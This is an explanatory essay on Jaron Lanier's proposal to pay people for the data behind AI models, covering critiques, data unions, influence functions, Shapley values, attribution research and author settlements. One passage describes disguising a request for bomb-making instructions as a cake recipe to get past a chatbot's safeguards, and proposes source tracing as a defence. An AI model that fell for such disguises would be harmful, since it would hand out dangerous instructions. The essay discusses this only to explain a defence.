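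Payments between users do not help the average user, though, because every dollar one user receives is a dollar another has spent. People who contribute a lot and use little can still come out ahead. The average user gains only if money comes from outside the group, for example from the companies' profits, or if the whole economy grows. Lanier told Nieman Lab that he believed the economy would grow. Brito complained, with reason, that Lanier had offered no evidence.

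### Kodak and the farms

Donald Boudreaux, an economist at George Mason University, criticized Lanier's comparison of Kodak's 140,000 employees with Instagram's 13. In *Means Are Not Ends*, Boudreaux (2013) rewrote Lanier's paragraph to be about farming, which once employed 90% of the population and now employs about 1%, repeating Lanier's question, "Where did all those jobs disappear?" He added that, by Lanier's logic, people would get richer if every gallon of drinking water suddenly took many workers to manufacture.

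The example shows that a country can lose jobs in one industry without becoming poorer. People who left the farms found other paid work, and food became cheaper. Lanier accepted that jobs become obsolete. But in *Jaron Lanier*, a May 2013 interview with Salon, he said new ones had appeared only because of a "social contract" that let people earn money even for pleasant work, such as driving a car instead of looking after horses. Techdirt replied that nobody had ever made such a bargain, and that employers created jobs because customers wanted goods and services.

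Masnick's explanation is more convincing for taxi drivers, because passengers pay to get somewhere. Lanier's point that Instagram still needs its contributors is stronger, since modern farms do not need the labourers who left. But the comparison with Kodak still fails, because Instagram's users correspond to the families who bought Kodak's film and cameras to take pictures, not to the employees who made them.

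### Informal benefits

Brito and Masnick both thought Lanier had overlooked how companies already compensate their users. People who post videos get free hosting, an audience and an easy way to stay in touch with friends. Brito argued that people would stop posting if they did not think the exchange was worthwhile. He also argued that explicit payment already exists where it makes more sense, as on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people small amounts for small tasks.

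Lanier had addressed this in Salon a few weeks before either of them wrote, using the same argument he makes about translators. He argued that a job at Kodak came with formal benefits like a salary and a pension, while a popular Instagram account brings only informal ones like reputation and favours. He compared these informal benefits to the economy of a slum and said "you have to sing for your supper for every meal".

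This is his strongest reply. Brito shows that each exchange is worth making at the time, but people can make thousands of worthwhile exchanges for services such as free hosting and still have no savings when they fall ill or grow old. Lanier explains why people need money, but he doesn't show whether micropayments would bring them enough of it. A pension of $1.40 a year would be useless. A government could also tax the companies and spend the proceeds on health care and pensions, without working out who had contributed which photograph.

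The two sides also disagreed about how many people already earned money online. Masnick noted that Kickstarter, a website where the public funds creative projects, had passed 100,000 projects, and that the successful 44% had raised $535 million. That is about $12,000 per successful project, before expenses. Lanier had looked for musicians who made a living by promoting themselves online, and found about 50 in hip-hop and perhaps a few hundred in all of American music. Both could easily be right, because very few of the many people earning money online were making a living from it.

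### The criticism from the left

Lucas shared Lanier's worry about the power of siren servers such as Facebook, but he thought Lanier's plan would extend the market into the rest of life. Under the plan, people would own all the data they produced, even as a side effect of existing, and would charge for its use. In the New Left Review, Lucas called this a market utopia and wrote that he could hardly imagine a more banal one than putting a price on everything people say.

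Lucas also asked who would bring the scheme about. Lanier had considered geeks, start-ups, governments and the siren servers themselves, and Lucas read him as leaning towards a cartel of the servers. That would leave the companies that had grown rich on free data to redesign the economy so that they had to pay for it. Lucas feared that these companies would keep their power, whereas Brito feared a regulator with too much. The distinction between formal and informal benefits addresses neither concern, because it is about what people need, not who would be in charge.

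Lanier mostly answered questions like these by saying that the plan was unfinished. In a passage Brito quotes, he wrote that the proper limits of government and "many other huge questions cannot be addressed yet". Lucas treated the book partly as satire and thought it would be unfair to quarrel with the details. Being unfinished excuses the plan's missing details, such as the price of a repost, but it is a weaker excuse for not saying who would be in control, because the rest of the design depends on that. Still, an unfinished plan is useful if it prompts someone to write a better one, and Lanier helped write a better one five years later.

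### Data as labour

In 2018 Lanier, Glen Weyl and three colleagues published "Should We Treat Data as Labor?", a short paper in an economics journal. They argued that companies treat data as capital, a by-product of people's leisure that belongs to whoever collects it, and that society should instead treat it as the product of work. They blamed people's low pay for their data partly on monopsony, a market with so few buyers that they can hold prices down. Their remedies included competition, regulation and unions of data workers.

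Lanier and Weyl developed the idea of the union in "A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society", published later that year. Each person would join one or more "mediators of individual data", organisations that would negotiate royalties or wages for their members, check the quality of the data, and handle the accounts and legal work. The mediators would have a duty to act in their members' interests.

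Intermediaries would deal with much of the transaction cost problem. If 100 million people each had to make a contract with ten companies, there would be a billion contracts. With 50 intermediaries there would be 500, plus the membership agreements. An intermediary could also sell a company a licence for a flat yearly fee and divide the money among its members afterwards, much as music societies collect from bars and pay songwriters. Nobody would then have to pay a cent to look at a photograph, which removes most of Masnick's objection. Intermediaries and companies would settle prices by bargaining, so Brito's central regulator would have less to do.

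Intermediaries would also give individuals more bargaining power. A company loses almost nothing when one person withdraws their data, but it might lose a good deal if ten million people did so together. This partly answers Lucas's complaint, provided the intermediaries stay independent of the companies. It does not answer his objection to putting a price on everything, and a large intermediary could itself become powerful and hard for its members to control.

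Eric Posner, a law professor, and Weyl estimated in their book *Radical Markets* (2018) that paying for data could eventually raise the income of an American family of four by more than $20,000 a year. They assumed that AI would come to make up 10% of the economy within about 20 years, that fair pay would make this part of the economy 30% more productive, and that workers would receive two-thirds of its income, as they roughly do elsewhere. The share of the economy going to people who supply data would then be:

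10% × 1.3 × 2/3 ≈ 8.7%

In an economy of $20 trillion, about the size of America's in 2018, that is $1.7 trillion, or some $5,300 for each of 327 million people and $21,000 for a family of four. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumptions. If data suppliers received a tenth of the income instead of two-thirds, the family would get about $3,200. The two-thirds share is the most doubtful assumption, because AI companies also spend heavily on chips, electricity and engineers, and the engineers' salaries also have to come out of labour's share.

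"Too Much Data" (2022), by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, gives a reason to expect low prices for data, which is that one person's data often reveals something about other people. Suppose Ann and Bob are similar, and each would want $10 to give up their privacy. Once Bob has sold his data, the company can guess most of what it wants to know about Ann, so she has only $2 worth of privacy left to protect and will accept little more than that. If each expects the other to sell, both may sell for about $2 and lose $20 worth of privacy between them. In the economists' model, competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse, which counts against one of the remedies in the 2018 paper.

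An intermediary that bargained for Ann and Bob together could hold out for $20, so the result is a better argument against individual sales than against collective ones. But the intermediary would have to represent nearly everyone who resembled them, or the company could learn the same things from people it didn't represent. Acemoglu and colleagues proposed a different kind of mediator, which would alter the data before passing it on so that it revealed less about people who had not agreed to share theirs.

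The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen objected to the idea that paying people for their data settles what they are owed. In "A Relational Theory of Data Governance" (2021), she argued that companies collect data mainly to learn about groups, and that individual claims cannot represent everyone affected by the results. In her example, a person uploads a picture of a tattoo, and the police use the data to class somebody else with a similar tattoo as a gang member. No payment to the uploader would help the person the police classed as a gang member. Viljoen wanted democratic institutions to decide which uses of data to allow. An intermediary paid out of its members' royalties would have a financial reason to allow more uses.

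## Tracing and paying the contributors to large models, 2023 to 2026

Dividing royalties requires a record of whose work people used. A music society can count how often a radio station plays each song, but a large language model writes without listing its sources, because training blends every text into the same numerical settings, called parameters.

Lanier admitted in "There Is No A.I." that his proposal would require technical research and new policies. He planned to start with the most influential contributors. NAB Amplify reports that he thought unions, guilds and professional groups might bring in more people later. According to UCTV, he spoke in his Berkeley talk that September of a "provenance calculation mechanism" that would show the relative influence of particular inputs. Whether anyone can build such a mechanism depends partly on how "influence" is defined.

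### Support and influence

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to trace a model's answer to texts. Corroborative attribution looks for texts that support the answer, while contributive attribution looks for texts that caused the model to give it. These can be different texts. For example, if a chatbot correctly says when a medieval bridge was finished, a history of the bridge may contain the date even though the chatbot would have given the same answer without that history. In some experiments the paper cites, influential texts did not state the relevant fact, but the model learned from them about the kind of thing or relationship involved.

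The most direct way to measure a text's influence is to train the model again without it and compare the results. This is far too expensive to do for every text, so researchers use influence functions to estimate what would happen. If an engineer gives a training text *z* a little more weight, *e*, the effect on an output *q* is roughly:

change in L(*q*) ≈ −*e* × ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

L is the loss, which is high when the model predicts a text badly. The gradient ∇L(*z*) lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss on *z* rises as that parameter increases, and ∇L(*q*) is the same kind of list for the output. The Hessian, H, is a table of how the slope of the overall training loss changes as the parameters move. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the push from *z* into the distance the parameters would move, which is greater where the loss curves gently. The raised T, for "transposed", turns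 the first list from a column into a row so that the multiplication gives a single number.

In a model with one parameter, let the gradients be −3 for *q* and −4 for *z*, and let H be 2. Giving *z* an extra weight of 0.01 changes the loss on *q* by −0.01 × (−3) × ½ × (−4) = −0.06, so the model becomes more likely to produce that output.

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, so researchers have to use much smaller approximations. They also need a gradient for every training text they want to score. The formula describes a tiny change to a model that has fully settled, but developers usually stop training before that point. Removing a text is also a bigger change than reweighting it, and Matlin and colleagues warn that an estimate of one kind of change does not justify conclusions about another. They also note that the scores of individual documents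 do not add up to the effect of the whole group, which is a problem for anyone using them to divide a sum of money.

Matlin and colleagues describe a 2025 test by Zachary Coalson and colleagues on Pythia-160M, a small model with 160 million parameters. Coalson's group trained it on a billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and used EK-FAC, a method of approximating influence functions, to find the documents most responsible for toxic output. Leaving out the 10% of documents ranked most responsible reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Leaving out half reduced it by 33% but made the model 21% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text.

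The scores had not separated toxic passages from common words or from odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers corrected for this and suppressed certain groups of tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its earlier level in models of up to a billion parameters. Influence functions can therefore identify real causes, but a royalty based on the original document scores would have paid authors partly for using words like "the" and "of".

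### Microsoft's search for sources

In March 2025 Microsoft was looking for researchers to work on "training-time provenance", reportedly with Lanier's involvement, according to CCStartup's *Microsoft is exploring a way to credit contributors to AI training data* (2025). The aim was to train models so that the effect of the data stayed visible. In May 2026 Lanier and two Microsoft colleagues published research on a different approach, which is to leave training much as it is and look for the sources afterwards.

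In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) further trained nine existing models, with between about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and then asked them questions about the articles. The people and places in the articles did not exist, so the models could hardly have learned about them anywhere else, and the researchers knew the correct source of each answer.

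Their best method used a small neural network that learned to match answers with articles. They trained it partly on decoys, which kept an article's subject and style but lacked the fact in question. On average, a correct source was among its top ten suggestions 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the best ordinary text search. The network's rate was 77.2% for plainly worded questions, but only 17.7% for indirect ones.

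The method takes little computation, because a computer can process each article once and afterwards only compare stored numbers. The researchers also described a more direct test, which mixes an article's internal pattern into the model and measures whether the answer becomes more likely. This test would require a separate run of the model on every article for each answer traced.

The method improves on text search, but on an easier problem than the one Lanier's proposal poses. Commercial models learn from far more than a few thousand articles, and many of the facts they learn have thousands of sources. Li and colleagues make no claim about causes and offer the method as an aid for human auditors, not as an automated way to assign legal or causal responsibility. If a company used it to split a royalty among the ten highest-ranked articles, no correct source would receive anything in about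 48% of cases.

Lanier has also suggested a use for provenance that can tolerate more mistakes. In *Will AI kill our creativity or enhance it?*, a 2025 interview on the neuroscientist David Eagleman's podcast Inner Cosmos, he imagined somebody disguising a request for bomb-making instructions as a request for a cake recipe. If the main sources behind the answer included a document about a bomb, the disguise would fail. This requires only finding supporting documents, but the Microsoft method did worst on indirect questions. The method might still be useful as one check among several. The Foresight Institute says that in his May 2026 interview for its Existential Hope podcast, Lanier discussed an approach to safety inspired by multi-factor authentication, which requires more than one kind of proof for logging in.

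### Two copies of the same text

Even if a text's influence on a model could be measured perfectly, someone would still have to choose how to turn influence into pay. Suppose Ann and Bob each post the same explanation of fractions. Either copy alone would add 10 units of value to a model, and both together would also add 10. If the company removes only one copy, the model loses no value because the other is still there. A rule that pays each person for the value the model would lose without their copy would therefore pay both Ann and Bob nothing.

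The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, instead averages what each person's text adds over all the orders in which the texts could arrive. If Ann's arrives first, it adds 10 and Bob's adds nothing. If Bob's arrives first, the amounts are reversed. Each therefore gets 5, and the payments add up to the 10 that the two texts created together.

The Shapley value is fairer to Ann and Bob, but it is much harder to calculate. Twenty texts can form about a million training sets, and an exact calculation would require training a model on each one and measuring its value. Researchers can estimate the Shapley value by sampling some of the orders in which the texts could be added, but even this is hard for a large model, which learns from billions of texts.

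Lanier saw a version of this problem. He told Eagleman that a chatbot could list the top twelve sources of an answer, but that it would need a "fungibility measure" as well as an influence measure, to show how easily other people's work could have replaced each source. For a picture of a cat playing the banjo, any of a million cat pictures may have worked as a source. He was willing to have contributors of such common material receive tiny payments.

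The removal rule is a reasonable way to encourage new work, but it is less convincing as a way to pay people what they have earned. If a thousand teachers explained fractions equally well, each would get 0.01 units under the Shapley value and nothing under the removal rule, even though a company with none of their explanations would have a worse product.

Eagleman also asked why a poet should get the credit for a poem that owes everything to the surrounding culture. Lanier replied that people have to treat authors as sources partly on faith, because technology makes no sense unless it serves people. He called the result "rough justice" and said authors whose work had been copied could still use copyright law. His answer gives a reason to stop tracing at the poet but doesn't explain how to decide how much the poet should get.

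### Ten dollars each

If AI companies put $10 billion a year into a fund for a billion contributors, equal shares would be $10 each. If half the money instead went to the million most influential contributors, they would get $5,000 each and everybody else about $5. Tracing hardly matters when shares are equal, but with the unequal split, a mistake about who belongs in the top million would cost somebody almost $5,000.

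Even $5,000 is not enough to live on. If the fund paid salaries of $50,000 from the same $5 billion, it could choose only 100,000 people, or one contributor in 10,000. Like Brito's estimate for Instagram, the example shows how little the average person gets when a great many people share the money.

Lanier told Eagleman that payments for existing work might be less than a nickel, but thought this missed the point because he expects entirely new kinds of work. In his example, future people use a printer to extend their bodies so that they can fly in space without a suit, and those who supply the best data for the printer's AI system get rich. The Foresight Institute describes his proposal as a "third option" besides mass unemployment and government handouts.

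New markets could create well-paid work, and the fund's $10 billion is an invented figure that might be far too small. But a market for unusual data would mostly pay people who have such data to sell, whereas a basic income pays everyone. Lanier accepted in the same conversation that not everybody can be expected to be creative, and said that creativity must not become the measure of a person's worth. People who are not creative would still need another source of income, so data dignity could supplement a basic income more easily than replace it.

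### Three thousand dollars a book

Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it downloaded from pirate libraries. According to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* (2026), the fund covers about 500,000 works at roughly $3,000 each, and the company's last instalment is due by 25 September 2027. Pawlak's *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (2026) reports that a federal judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026 and overruled all 53 objections. Payments are due within 28 days after the appeal deadline passes, or after any appeal ends, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

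The Anthropic settlement is compensation for piracy. An earlier judge in the case had ruled that AI companies could train on books they had bought legally, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Under that ruling, a company that buys a novel for $20 owes its author nothing more for training on it.

Licences pay authors for the training itself. In November 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 a book to let an AI company train on their work for three years. Bloomberg identified the company as Microsoft. HarperCollins would receive another $2,500, and authors could refuse. The licence is closer to data dignity than the settlement is, because it requires consent and pays for a lawful use.

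Neither arrangement pays by measured influence, so a book that affects a million answers earns the same as one that affects none. Still, the settlement weakens the objection that finding and paying many contributors is impossible. Pawlak writes that the authors' lawyers reported a claims rate of 91.3%. Books are an easy case, though, because they have title pages and publishers, which most forum posts and photographs do not.

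Companies can also pay for new data when they receive it, without any tracing. Brown (2023) reports in *Jaron Lanier, “the Father of VR”, addresses tech enthusiasts at UC Berkeley* that Lanier recalled in his talk there a vision system from the 1990s that failed to recognise African Americans because its developers had trained it on an all-white engineering team. He asked why people could not be motivated to improve training data. A company with that problem could buy more varied photographs. The sellers would get the kind of one-time fee that Lanier hoped to improve on in 2013, but they would not have to wait for anyone to solve data attribution.

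### Readers, privacy and cheating

Many users may not care about sources. Somebody who asks a chatbot for a Christmas card probably wants a good card, not a list of twelve illustrators. Lanier replied to Eagleman that the list would let users ask the chatbot to drop one source and use another. Some people would enjoy this, and artists could gain admirers. But payment does not depend on users' interest in sources, since a songwriter can receive a royalty for a song played in a bar even if the customers don't know who wrote it.

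Privacy is a harder problem, because to pay the author of an anonymous post about an illness, somebody has to connect the post with a name and a bank account. According to NAB Amplify, Lanier would connect digital work with "the humans who want to be known for having made it", which suggests that people could decline. On Beauty At Work he said that some anonymity is good, and gave the example of voting, where ballots are secret even though everyone can know who the other citizens are. An intermediary could likewise keep its members' names from the AI company. People who needed the money would still feel pressure to give up their anonymity, and a tool that traces answers to documents could expose people who had never asked for payment.

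Payment would also attract cheats. Under the Shapley value, Ann could earn more by posting a second copy of her explanation under another name. The three copies would then be worth 3.33 units each, so her share would rise from 5 to 6.67 while Bob's fell to 3.33. In USC Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, Lanier proposed developing ways to turn off the influence of data from malicious, incompetent or useless sources. His fungibility measure would also make plain copies less profitable.

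A cheat could get around both by rewording other people's work, which a chatbot can do in seconds. The Microsoft experiment counted a paraphrase of an article as a correct source because it contained the same facts. This makes sense for an auditor looking for evidence, but a payment system would also have to identify who wrote the facts down first.

### Text that machines write

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models produced. Crediting contributors then requires tracing the newer model's answer to a machine-written text, and tracing that text to the people whose work trained the older model. If each step independently found a correct source 52% of the time, both would succeed about 27% of the time.

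Boran reports that Lanier is somewhat amused that chatbots now write fluent defences of data dignity because they were trained on so much text about it. If a company trained its next model on one of those defences, Lanier would have a good claim to be a source, even though he did not write it. His view of AI as a collaboration would still apply, but the collaborators would be harder to identify.

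Automatic rewards make the problem worse. A developer can have a model attempt a programming task thousands of times and reward it whenever the program passes a test. The developer can also reward mathematical proofs that a checker accepts, as Lean accepted Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The model then learns from its own successful attempts. People wrote the texts that made those attempts possible, but they may not have written anything like the solution.

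When engineers say they have enough data, Lanier replies that people in the future will be creative in ways nobody can foresee. This explains why companies might still need people, but not how to divide the credit for what a model learned by practising. One could extend his idea to pay the people who wrote the tests and built the checker, since their influence is much easier to record. But many of them already receive a salary for this work, and paying them would do little for the translators and musicians he set out to help.
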